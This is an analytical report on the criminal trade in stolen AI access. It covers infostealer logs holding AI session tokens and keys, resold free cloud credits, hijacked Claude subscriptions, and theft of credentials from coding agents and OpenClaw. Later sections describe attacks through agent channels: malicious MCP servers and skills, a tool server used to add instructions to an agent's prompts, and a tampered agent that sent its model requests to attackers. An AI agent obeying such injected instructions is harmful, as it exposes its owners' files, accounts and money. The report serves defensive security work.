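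Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 27, 2025) named four of the defendants and described a network with a division of labour much like that of the infostealer trade. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. The customers made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities, and wanted a model without its safeguards more than a cheap one. The network took the keys from public sources where their owners had exposed them, so it again needed no infostealer.

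A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on, and some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users. The sender may have had reasons to exaggerate, and nobody has confirmed the number.

### What did Okta find in 5,871 logs?

By 2026 AI accounts were common in ordinary logs. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, examined 7 GB of logs that someone had released for free on Telegram on August 2, 2026. Sellers give logs away to attract subscribers. These logs came from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. One computer was infected with the infostealer Remus when its owner, a person in Israel, downloaded a tampered copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV.

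The table gives Okta's counts of session tokens, with each service's share of the infected computers added.

| Service | Tokens | Unexpired on August 2 | Computers | Share of computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 6.9% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 | 4.2% |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 154 | 2.6% |
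| Notion | 90 | 79 | 86 | 1.5% |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 | 0.6% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 | 0.4% |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 | 0.4% |
| Pika AI | 20 | 17 | 20 | 0.3% |

Okta concluded that most of the computers held AI-related session tokens. This is true if every Google login counts as AI-related. A Google token opens the Gemini chatbot, but it also opens email and everything else in the account, so a person who has only used Gmail would count too. Without Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the table covers at most 750 computers, or 13%, and fewer if some people used several of the services.

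OpenAI is missing from the table because its tokens come in a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 tokens in that format and says that most were OpenAI's, but it doesn't say how many computers they came from. Anthropic's tokens averaged 1.4 per computer. If OpenAI's did too, they came from about 18% of the computers if they were a bare majority of the 2,937, and from about 36%, or 2,100 computers, if they were all of them. Some of these computers presumably held Anthropic tokens as well, since many people who use Claude probably also use ChatGPT. I estimate that roughly a fifth to a half of the computers held a token for a specialized AI service, which is a large share for a free batch of logs.

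Only 29% of the Anthropic tokens were unexpired when the logs were released, compared with 94% of Google's. Some of the unexpired tokens must have belonged to sessions that had already ended. A free release may also lack the best accounts, since sellers have good reason to remove them first.

Working API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24 of them, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, so at most one computer in 245 had one. They are probably more common among the corporate victims in Wiz's data, who are more likely to be programmers.

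The logs also contained personal details that a thief could use for phishing long after the logins had stopped working. Okta counted 44,791 tokens in a format that websites use to carry information about a user. Only 555 were likely to be logins for AI services, but nearly 18% of all the tokens contained a name, phone number or email address in plain text.

These counts don't measure demand, because the malware took whatever was in the browser. Okta's other findings are better evidence of demand. It saw log-sorting software that lets users pick out session tokens for AI services, and at least one vendor that specialized in such tokens. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds that many sellers offer the tokens with a program that checks whether they still work. Neither report gives a price for a stolen session.

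### Stolen accounts and resold free credits

Kirk, who works at Okta, also reports that sellers offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the official subscription price. These sellers operate in a grey market that often doesn't depend on stolen accounts. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines one such service, called Poison Claude. Amazon was giving new cloud customers $100 in free credit, which they could spend on AI models. Poison Claude acquired accounts with this credit, pooled them, and sent its customers' requests through them. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price.

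A $100 credit sold at those rates brings in $5 to $15, so the seller profits only if each account costs less than that. Someone therefore has to open accounts in bulk. At one AI video company that offered free trials, Okta counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. One Okta report says this took one month, and another says three years.

Okta's research describes Poison Claude as a scheme based on free credit, although Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* presents it as a shop for stolen sessions. The service had 881 users, 872 of them active, according to figures its operators exposed by mistake. Okta also found a similar service that claimed to use the larger credits that cloud and AI companies give to startups. The companies that hand out the credit bear the cost of these schemes, whereas a stolen account harms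 its owner and whoever refunds them.

Customers accept considerable risks for the discount. The operator can read and sell every prompt, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. But many customers have no legal alternative, because American companies don't offer their best models in China. Okta thinks the Chinese-language grey market is much larger than the English-language one.

The grey market also limits what thieves can charge, since customers who only want cheap answers don't care whose account produces them. A stolen account even has a disadvantage, because its owner may notice the theft. One vendor sold Okta's researchers a newly created account for $40, arguing that it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. He also promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial, but it never did, and the researchers found that he had a history of cheating customers.

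Stolen access can be worth thousands of dollars even at a discount. Okta lists three recent losses: $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 in AI credits for a company that tests AI, and nearly $1 million for a third victim. It attributes the $600,000 loss to a stolen API key but doesn't explain how the other two began. A thief who resold $25,000 worth of usage at 70% to 90% off would make $2,500 to $7,500.

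### Anthropic's warning about stolen Claude sessions

Some thieves used hijacked Claude accounts to charge the owner's saved payment card rather than to use the AI. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes criminals who got in with leaked passwords or stolen sessions and bought gift subscriptions with the card. They could then resell the gift codes for cryptocurrency.

In late August 2026, Anthropic began emailing users to warn them about a thief who was after access to Claude. The warning became public because recipients posted the email. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (Malwarebytes, 2026) and *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) reproduce much of it. Anthropic wrote that general-purpose malware had copied the sessions along with everything else, and that a "bad actor" had now started "picking the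 Claude sessions out of what it collected". This is the best public evidence that demand developed for AI sessions that malware had first collected by accident.

*Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the email named Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a few Macs. The list includes all three leading families in Flashpoint's 2026 count. RedLine is more surprising, since police had disrupted it almost two years earlier, but Anthropic told users their computers might have been infected for some time.

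Victims may have noticed their usage limits refilling and then running out while they weren't using Claude. According to Malwarebytes, subscribers can buy extra usage and have Claude top it up automatically from their card, so a thief could trigger charges beyond the monthly plan. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved cards and refunded the unauthorized charges it found. It also told users to remove the malware before logging back in, because otherwise the thief could steal the next session. Its email doesn't seem to have given the number of victims. One recipient traced the infection to a pirated game, and SOCRadar's *Anthropic Links Claude Session Theft to Infostealer Malware* (2026) notes that the attempt to misuse that person's account failed.

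SOCRadar, a security company, argues that a stolen session may give access to things more valuable than usage. Depending on the type of account and its settings, the thief might also read old conversations, uploaded files and an organization's shared projects. Users can also connect Claude to their email and file storage, and someone holding the session could presumably ask Claude to search those too. One stolen cookie would then give access to several accounts, including some whose own cookies had expired. The argument is plausible, but the reports on this campaign describe only stolen usage.

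### When did AI accounts and keys reach each milestone?

The delays below are measured from ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI was already selling access by API key before then, so the true delays for keys are somewhat longer.

| Milestone | Accounts and sessions | Delay | API keys for AI services | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | – | Before ChatGPT | – |
| First theft | By June 2023 (Group-IB), probably December 2022 | At most 7 months | By August 2026 (Okta's logs), probably earlier | At most 45 months |
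| Dedicated collection | Not needed | – | Reported by September 2026, without the names of the families | At most 46 months |
| Standard collection | Already in place at release | None | Not established | At least 49 months if it hasn't happened |
| Separate sale | March 2023 for accounts; by September 2026 for session tokens | 4 months; at most 46 months | Resold access by December 2024; unclear for the keys themselves | At most 25 months for access |

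API keys reached these milestones in the reverse order. Criminals were reselling access by December 2024, 21 months before Okta reported that newer infostealers had rules for AI keys. As with cloud keys, the first sellers could find the keys in public. Their customers bought the use of a model and never had to handle a key, because the seller kept it. Access to AI can therefore become a standard product even if no shop lists the keys.

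ChatGPT accounts went on sale within four months, far sooner than cookies or cloud keys, but criminals already knew how to steal and sell accounts for services such as Netflix. Claude sessions are a better measure of how long thieves take to start targeting a credential they already collect. Infostealers were probably collecting ChatGPT accounts by December 2022, and Anthropic warned 44 months later that someone was picking out Claude sessions. Part of that gap may reflect late detection, and part probably reflects the price of AI, since an account that can run up thousands of dollars in usage is a much better target than a $20 subscription.

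## Which infostealers now take the credentials of AI agents?

By October 2026, security companies had named at least eleven infostealers with rules for collecting data from AI coding tools. One of them, Remus, seems to be an offshoot of Lumma, so a leading infostealer family probably now collects this data. None of the eleven has a confirmed rule for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent whose secrets were found in an infostealer log in February 2026.

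### What does an agent store that a browser doesn't?

A chatbot's website leaves a session token in the browser and keeps most other data on its own servers. An agent that runs on the user's computer must log in to services when nobody is there to type a password, so it needs secrets that it can read without help. Rubín, who leads a threat research team at the security company Gen, found in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that these secrets are concentrated in predictable places, sometimes in plain text.

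| What the agent stores | Why it needs it | What a thief could do with it | Can the owner cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key or login token | To use the language model | Run the model at the owner's expense, or resell the access | Yes |
| Tokens and keys for connected services | To read and change code, mail, tickets or databases | Use those services with the agent's permissions | Yes, one service at a time |
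| Device key | To prove that a message comes from an approved device | Sign messages as that device | Presumably, by pairing the device again |
| Written memory and transcripts | To remember the user and earlier work | Learn what the user does, for whom and with which systems | No |

Some agents store a refresh token alongside the login token. A thief can sometimes exchange the refresh token for new login tokens and so keep access after the original login token expires.

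The services connected to an AI agent are often worth more than the model. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor write and run programs for a developer. According to SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026), such an agent typically holds tokens for every code repository the developer has approved, cloud keys, database logins, and credentials for the systems that test and publish software during a working session. It may also connect to the company's chat and task lists through MCP servers.

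An ordinary browser log can also open dozens of accounts, though many of them are probably worthless. An agent has fewer connections, but its owner chose them for current work and has already approved them. The number of accounts that one theft opens depends on how the agent stores its secrets:

accounts opened = connected services × share with a reusable secret on the computer × share of those secrets that still work

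Rubín cautions that stolen settings don't open every service. Some connections use short-lived tokens, some keep their secrets in storage protected by the operating system, and others ask the user to approve each login. As an invented example, if an agent connects to ten services, the stolen settings contain reusable secrets for six of them, and half of those secrets still work, the thief can get into three accounts.

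A thief can learn from the written memory which of the accounts matter. Developers give their agents source code, error logs and internal documents, and sometimes paste in passwords or keys. Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026) includes a mock-up of a memory file in which an agent has saved the password for an employer's network at the user's request. The employee could change that password after a theft, but could not undo the theft of a transcript about, for example, an invention the company hasn't patented yet.

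### Did the malware go looking for OpenClaw?

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs continuously on its user's computer, where it can read files and log in to email and messaging accounts. Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) dates the agent's first release to November 2025. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Interest grew rapidly in late January 2026, and by March 5 the project had about 265,000 stars on GitHub. Stars work like bookmarks, so they don't measure how many people had installed it.

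Hudson Rock's January 26 article, which used the agent's original name, called the agent "The New Primary Target for Infostealers" but reported no theft. The article is better evidence of Hudson Rock's predictions than of what infostealers were doing, because it is inconsistent about whether any were targeting the agent yet. It says the company was already seeing RedLine, Lumma and Vidar adapt, but that passage appears under the heading "How Infostealers Will Adapt" and mostly describes general file-collecting features. Elsewhere, the article describes specific targeting as something "we expect".

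The first theft became public three weeks later, on February 16 according to Intel 471. Hudson Rock found that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files, including the token for the agent's gateway, the private key of the victim's device, and the agent's instructions and memory. Because the agent's instructions were to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organizing, Hudson Rock inferred that the memory probably held private messages and calendar entries. It did not report that anyone had used the stolen secrets.

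Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News that the malware was likely a variant of Vidar. Intel 471 repeated this in March without the "likely" and without new evidence.

Press accounts differ on whether the malware was looking for OpenClaw. eSecurity Planet's *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* describes malware that searched for the agent's folder by name. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* reports, despite its title, that the malware didn't appear to target OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock's page partly supports both accounts. The company wrote that the malware had no OpenClaw module and used a "broad file-grabbing routine" that looked for sensitive file types and certain folder names, such as OpenClaw's. It also wrote that the malware had captured the agent's data "inadvertently".

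If OpenClaw's folder was on Vidar's list of files to collect, somebody had added it and the theft was deliberate. That person would have had to act quickly, because Hudson Rock was still calling the software ClawdBot on January 26, but it is possible because Vidar's customers can change the list for their own copy. Hudson Rock didn't publish the list, and it may have given its example only to show what a sweep can pick up.

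The evidence therefore supports a general file sweep, which counts as a first theft but not as dedicated collection. Even if one customer had added the folder, that would show that customer's interest, not a decision by Vidar's developers.

Hudson Rock expected dedicated modules to follow soon, and Intel 471 wrote on March 12 that developers would probably add collection rules for OpenClaw. Meanwhile, criminals were using the agent's name as bait. Intel 471 found a copy of the OpenClaw website that installed StealC. It also found an advertisement for a similar-looking assistant; the ad had over a million views on X and led to infostealers for both Windows and Mac. People who fall for a fake installer may not have an agent to steal from yet, but malicious add-ons reach people who already have one. Intel 471 cites Trend Micro, a security company, which found 39 such add-ons for OpenClaw that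 led users or their agents to install Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs.

### A module from a game-cheating forum

Kynx, the first infostealer publicly shown to have a module for AI coding tools, came from a small developer. SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* traces it to an advertisement that a regular member of a Turkish game-cheating forum posted in January 2026. The seller admitted using Google's Gemini to help write the malware and offered four versions, one of them free. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) dates SOCRadar's analysis to August 7.

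Kynx has a separate module for eight tools: Claude Code, ChatGPT's desktop app, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Codeium, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor VS Code. OpenClaw isn't among them. For several of these, the module copies the local database of session and project data.

This module meets the test for dedicated collection, but the date it was added is uncertain. SOCRadar examined a copy built on June 3, 2026, so the module existed by then. The January advertisement was for an earlier version, and the features SOCRadar quotes from it don't include the module. Counting from January would therefore make criminals seem to have adapted up to five months sooner than the evidence shows.

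Kynx is weak evidence of demand for agent credentials because it also collects from 16 gaming platforms, nine VPN services and many crypto wallets. Its developer seems to have added whatever might be worth something. The malware sorts stolen data into 13 categories, including wallets, games and the chat service Discord, but none is for AI tools. Customers would presumably have to look for AI tools' data among the miscellaneous files. SOCRadar also found that the checks meant to stop Kynx from running on researchers' computers didn't work as intended. SOCRadar doesn't report how many people Kynx has infected or whether anyone has lost an agent's credentials to it.

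### Are Aoki and Aokigahara the same malware?

Aoki shows more clearly how a developer adds AI credentials to an infostealer's targets, because researchers have versions from before and after the change. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) summarizes a report that Symantec published on October 15. When Symantec first saw Aoki earlier in 2026, the malware took data from browsers, wallets and password managers but ignored AI files. Newer versions take keys and tokens from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The newest version Symantec found also targets ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, two other coding assistants and Amazon cloud keys.

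The developer therefore added AI tools within a year of Aoki's first appearance and then kept extending the list. Adding an entry takes a developer very little work, so it shows only that AI credentials might earn enough to justify that work. It does not support Symantec's conclusion that criminals now consider AI credentials as valuable as payment cards and wallets. Comparing them with cards would require data on prices or sales.

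Eight days later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point had identified a new infostealer called Aokigahara. It takes logins and sessions for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, as well as cloud credentials and developers' secrets.

Aoki and Aokigahara may well be the same malware. Their names begin the same way, they were announced close together, and all three AI services that Boero names are also on Aoki's list. However, neither Coker nor Boero links the two names, and many new infostealers have similar targets. Symantec knew of no connection between Aoki and any existing family. Until someone publishes a comparison of the code, it is safer to count them as one, since counting both could exaggerate how many developers now target AI agents' credentials.

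### Has a leading family followed?

The leading infostealer families were already collecting logins for AI services without targeting them. SOCRadar's July study found over 3.1 million stolen credential records for OpenAI in logs from 2025. Across all the AI and developer platforms it examined, Lumma supplied 56% of the logs, RedLine 17% and StealC 13%. SOCRadar attributed these shares to how widespread the families were, not to any special interest in AI tools.

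Rubín provides the best evidence that this has changed. He examined the collection rules of recent infostealers and found entries for AI coding tools in nine of them. His article is undated but probably appeared in the second week of September 2026, because EnGenious' *Your Engineers AI Coding Sessions Are Already for Sale* (2026), from September 10, mentions two research reports on the subject from that week, and his seems to be one of them.

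The table compares the six infostealers whose AI targets are publicly known in some detail. All six meet the test for dedicated collection.

| Infostealer | AI tools on its list | Reported in 2026 | Position in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kynx | Claude Code, ChatGPT, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Codeium | August | Newcomer |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | September | Apparent offshoot of Lumma |
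| Amatera | Cline, Continue | September | Rented to other criminals |
| CallbackBeaver | Claude, Cursor | September | Fast-growing newcomer |
| Djinn (for Macs) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | September | Unclear |
| Aoki | Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, JetBrains AI Assistant, Kiro | October | Newcomer |

Whether a leading infostealer family specifically targets AI agents' credentials depends on whether Remus counts as part of Lumma. *Remus* (Krejsa and Rubín, 2026) attributes the malware to the Lumma family and dates its emergence to after the police action against Lumma and the exposure of its suspected operators. Flashpoint's *Remus Stealer* describes close similarities between the two in the control panel, logs and code, and reports that criminals are eager to buy Remus. Flashpoint also counts Remus with Lumma in its ranking of the leading families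 for 2026.

If Remus is a continuation of Lumma, one of the three leading infostealer families has rules for collecting coding agents' credentials. If someone else copied Lumma to make it, Remus is a popular newcomer and no leading family is confirmed to have such rules, since there is no public confirmation of them in Vidar, StealC or the original Lumma. On either view, agent credentials aren't yet a standard target, because most of the leading families would have to collect them.

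Infostealers with these rules were probably still a minority, judging by Gen's figures. Over three months, Gen detected Amatera and Remus on the computers of tens of thousands of its users. In each month of the first half of 2026, it detected an infostealer of some kind on more than 500,000 users' computers. If those three months were typical, Amatera and Remus together made up less than a fifth of the total. Gen counted detected attacks, not successful thefts, and a victim without a coding agent had no agent credentials to lose.

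Rubín also writes that AI tools were appearing in another infostealer's rules "almost every day". He names only nine infostealers, so this pace must either be very recent or include many small variants. CallbackBeaver is one of the more active infostealers, with more than 5,000 samples in 30 days, but developers often make many slightly different copies of the same malware to avoid detection.

A leading infostealer family could catch up very quickly. Many infostealers receive their collection rules from the operator's server, so the operator can add an agent without sending out new malware, and existing infections will then collect the agent's files too. The rules can also change without researchers noticing, since a sample they examined one month may receive a different list the next. Rubín treats an agent's absence from a list as true only at the time the list was checked. Adding a rule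 takes almost no work, so a developer who hasn't added one probably sees too few victims with agents or too few buyers.

Malware distributors are already trying to reach people who use coding agents. Security MEA's *Kaspersky Uncovers Infostealers Mimicking Popular AI Dev Tools* describes fake download pages for Claude Code and OpenClaw that install Amatera on Windows computers. Developers who want one coding agent may well have another, and Amatera has rules for two. IntelFusions reports that Wiz also saw malware disguised as files for the games Roblox and Valorant, which Wiz took as a sign that attackers target developers' personal computers. Gaming files were a common lure long before coding agents existed, so the fake downloads are better evidence that distributors are seeking out these users.

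Thieves are also getting better at sorting stolen data. *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (The Hacker News, November 2026) describes an infostealer that uses language models to estimate how much money each victim's data could bring in. If a thief's software can recognize a valuable key among miscellaneous files, the thief has less need for a rule written for that key, though this isn't evidence that VOLTA takes agent credentials.

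### How long has it taken so far?

The delay for coding assistants depends mostly on which product's release it is measured from. GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, but at first it only suggested code and needed little access to other services. Claude Code, which runs commands and changes files by itself, came out as a public preview in February 2025 and is closer to what "agent" means now. The table gives both delays but leaves out separate sale, because criminals can sell control of a running agent as well as copies of its secrets.

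| Milestone | OpenClaw | Delay since November 2025 | Coding assistants | Delay since GitHub Copilot | Delay since Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theft | By February 2026 (probably Vidar) | At most 3 months | By August 2026 (Cursor tokens in the logs that Okta examined), probably much earlier | At most 50 months | At most 18 months |
| Dedicated collection | No confirmed case | At least 13 months if it hasn't happened | By June 2026 (Kynx) | At most 48 months | At most 16 months |
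| Standard collection | No confirmed case | At least 13 months if it hasn't happened | Not by December 2026, on the public evidence | At least 54 months | At least 22 months |

The first recorded theft of a coding assistant's credentials came after the first infostealer module built to steal them. The first actual theft almost certainly came before that module or at about the same time, since infostealers that collect developers' files in bulk must have taken some agents' secrets. Nobody had much reason to report such a theft until agents became a separate topic of interest.

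OpenClaw credentials were first stolen three months after the agent's release, the shortest delay for any credential so far except ChatGPT logins, which infostealers could probably take within weeks. But a sweep needs no preparation, so the delay depends on how soon malware infects a computer that has the agent. The 13 months without a confirmed rule for OpenClaw aren't reassuring, because Bitcoin had been out for 29 months before the first known malware with a rule for its wallets appeared.

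The infostealer developers who added coding assistants but not OpenClaw may have done so because coding assistants have more users. They may also have decided that OpenClaw didn't need its own module. If a general file sweep already collects all of the agent's files, as it did in February, a module would mainly save the buyer from sorting them.

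## Are the channels that control agents being sold?

Public reports describe one clear attempt to sell access to another person's running AI agent, and no completed sale. Criminals have used agent-control channels far more often to spread ordinary malware.

### Copying an agent's secrets or steering the agent

A thief who copies an agent's secrets can use them from another computer until they expire or the owner cancels them. An intruder can instead steer the agent, giving it instructions and letting it log in with its own credentials. Short-lived tokens make copies less valuable, but they don't stop steering, because the agent renews them as it works. But steering works only while the agent is running and the intruder can reach it.

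An owner who leaves an agent's control page open to the internet can expose both the stored credentials and the agent itself. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organization, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control pages in January 2026. The researcher could read the credentials of connected applications and give an agent orders through its chat window, which led to full control of the isolated environment where the agent ran.

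An agent receives instructions, tools and model answers through several kinds of channel, and a buyer would value them for different reasons.

| Channel | What it does | What a buyer would get | Criminal use on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the running agent to its owner's devices and apps | All of the agent's permissions, while access lasts | A seller offered one as part of a bundle in February 2026 |
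| Chat bot | Lets the owner talk to the agent in a messaging app | Mainly the conversation between owner and agent | The same bundle included one |
| Tool server | Gives the agent tools and data, often as an MCP server | Whatever passes through that tool, such as email | An attacker copied users' email in September 2025 |
| Model address | Tells the agent where to send its requests for a language model | Everything the agent sends to the model, and influence over the answers | Attackers redirected requests in a campaign reported in October 2026 |
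| Add-on registry | Offers extra functions that users can install | Little hold over any one agent, but a way to reach many new victims | Criminals had placed hundreds of malicious add-ons by February 2026 |

The email case shows how valuable a single tool server can be. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, an MCP server that let AI assistants handle email through the service Postmark worked as advertised until September 2025, when a new version began secretly copying every message to an outside address. The attacker did not need to steal a password or give the agents any instructions.

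A tool server can also leak secrets that a thief then uses elsewhere. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that a flaw in this server exposed its users' session tokens to an attacker, who then broke into 56 projects. The attacker got in through a control channel but stole the tokens by copying them.

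### An executive's assistant for $25,000

On February 22, 2026, a user of the criminal forum BreachForums offered to sell access to a British chief executive's computer for a negotiable $25,000 in cryptocurrency. The executive's company, which has 11 to 50 employees, installs industrial robots and builds assembly machines. Simonovich (2026) documented the listing three days later for the security company Cato Networks in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*.

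The buyer would get full control of the computer, the company's production database and its website. The bundle also included the executive's OpenClaw assistant with all its conversations and memory, the login for its control page, and the token for the Telegram bot he used to talk to it. The assistant had stored details about his wife, children and hobbies. He was building a trading bot, so the seller also had the API keys for his account at Trading 212, an investment platform.

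Simonovich argues that the assistant was the real attraction and calls the case one of the first in which a criminal explicitly marketed an AI assistant as a way to gain access. The evidence is mixed. The listing's title put control of the computer, the database and administrator access ahead of the assistant's chat, but the seller also stressed that the executive was talking to the AI at that moment, which made him "a perfect target".

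That remark advertises a chance to listen in on the executive. The listing doesn't seem to have offered buyers a way to give the assistant orders unnoticed, though Cato's Etay Maor described it that way to VentureBeat, saying the assistant could be "your assistant if you buy access to this computer". A buyer who controlled the machine would also have controlled the agent.

The seller had joined the forum that month, written ten posts and had no reputation. Simonovich doesn't report that Cato tested the access or that anybody bought it. Herley and Florêncio's warning about rippers fully applies to such a seller. If a buyer thought the offer had a one in five chance of being genuine, the access would have to be worth $125,000 for the buyer to expect to break even, which is a lot for a company that the seller said had about £800,000 in assets.

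Someone who buys a company login from an access broker still has to find out what is on the network. Simonovich argues that an assistant has already done this work, because its memory describes the people, projects and accounts that matter. That could justify a higher price, but a single asking price is not enough evidence that it raised the price.

An offer from August 2025 is a useful comparison because its seller priced a copy of the data and live access separately. ZeroFox, a security company, found a forum user asking $5,000 for over 140,000 rows of data on American business owners and investors, taken from a company's customer database. For $10,000, the buyer would also get access to the database itself, with daily updates. Live access therefore added as much to the price as the copy cost on its own. The seller also accepted escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods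 arrive.

The executive's listing cost two and a half times as much as the database and its live access together, and it did not mention escrow. The two offers cover such different goods that the price gap is weak evidence of what an agent is worth.

The BreachForums offer came three months after OpenClaw's release, but it doesn't meet the test for separate sale because the buyer had to take the whole computer. Thirteen months after release, there was no confirmed case of control of an OpenClaw agent being sold separately. The offer was also far from a commodity, since it was a single item from one unknown seller at a negotiable price.

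### What do intruders do with AI systems they can reach?

The closest thing to an established market is the sale of access to language models. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. They linked part of this activity to a service that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price. One part of the operation looked for unprotected systems, another tested them, and the service sold access to them. This is LLMjacking, because customers bought the use of a model and did not get control of anyone's agent.

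Cohen and Fogel also saw a separate group probing MCP servers. By late January, those probes made up 60% of the attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel think the group was preparing to move deeper into companies' networks, and they report no resale of the servers it found. The absence of reported resale doesn't show a lack of demand, since a group with that aim would use the access itself.

Later observations suggest that attackers make money in more familiar ways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from many users or agents to different model providers. The attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports similar activity on the company's own decoys. Some of those attackers steered agents by sending them written instructions, but their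 successful sessions ended with mining software.

Mining needs only a computer, so those attackers ignored everything that sets an agent apart from other programs. But the decoys presumably contained no real person's email, files or bank accounts, so an intruder who found a working assistant might behave differently.

### Agent channels as a way to spread malware

OpenClaw users can install add-ons, called skills, from a public catalogue, ClawHub. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills in its first audit and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. VentureBeat reported that the total was 824 by mid-February 2026. The catalogue was also growing, so the share of malicious skills may have risen much less than the number.

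Fake MCP servers appeared in the same month. The AI security company Straiker found a copy of a server for Oura ring health data. Its creators used fake GitHub accounts to make it look respectable and got it into legitimate registries. Anyone who installed it risked an infostealer infection.

Island, a maker of business browsers, found a much larger operation that used about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to spread the infostealer StealC. More than 800 of them posed as AI skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026, and public AI catalogues listed these fakes more than 600 times. Island measured over 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but only about one repository in nine had an AI theme, and a download causes an infection only if someone runs the file.

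Registries do little to keep such fakes out. The security company OX indexed 15,465 public MCP servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces that list them, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

The best figures on criminal income come from Apiiro, another security company. On November 26, 2026, it reported two fake MCP servers that posed as helpers for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that on Windows the servers installed an infostealer and a clipboard hijacker, which replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the thief's own. The malware ran as soon as the agent started the server, before the user could approve or refuse any action by the agent.

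The hijacker's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, or roughly $5,000 a month. This total isn't the same as victims' losses, and it leaves out whatever the infostealer earned. Apiiro published no number of victims. Most of the money may have nothing to do with agents. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) notes that only two of the operation's 36 live repositories posed as MCP servers, while the rest posed as things like trading bots and wallet tools. If every repository had earned the same, the two MCP servers would have brought in less than $3,000.

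The operation's popularity was largely fake. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as though someone had created them in batches. The fake popularity worked well enough that one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by the day of the report, but the operators were still adding new ones two days later.

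In all these cases, criminals used the agent, or its owner's wish to extend it, as a new way to commit a familiar kind of theft. The infostealer that Apiiro found targeted browser data, wallets, stored passwords and chat accounts. A criminal who makes money from such theft doesn't need to sell the control channel.

Some attackers have installed agents of their own. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that put unwanted copies of OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers. A newly installed agent has neither the memory of its owner nor the owner-approved accounts that made the British executive's assistant attractive.

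### When the agent's requests went to the attackers

On October 12, 2026, Elastic, which makes search and security software, described a campaign that went further because the attackers stayed between the agent and its model. They posed as an investment programme called Apex and offered cryptocurrency startups funding, free credits for Claude and Gemini, and software for programmers. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that the group also appeared at industry conferences to seem genuine.

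One of the attackers' npm packages was a copy of a legitimate coding agent in which 1,351 of 1,363 files were identical to the original. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* that the other 12 files sent the agent's requests to the attackers' server, while the user believed they went to a well-known model service. The attackers received the prompts, the files the agent read and the output of its tools. In Elastic's test, the agent had to read a local file only once for the attackers to receive its contents.

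The package also gave the attackers a second channel to the agent by connecting it to a tool server they ran, through which they could add instructions to every prompt. But they used the agent to bring in ordinary malware, a back door on Macs and an infostealer on Windows. The infostealer took wallets and browser data as well as the settings of Claude, Cursor and Windsurf.

The packages are no longer available, and Cornelißen gives no number of victims. Neither account mentions an attempt to sell the redirected traffic. The attackers chose victims for their cryptocurrency and could presumably take it themselves, so, like other wallet thieves, they had little reason to look for a buyer.

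### How many agents could a seller offer?

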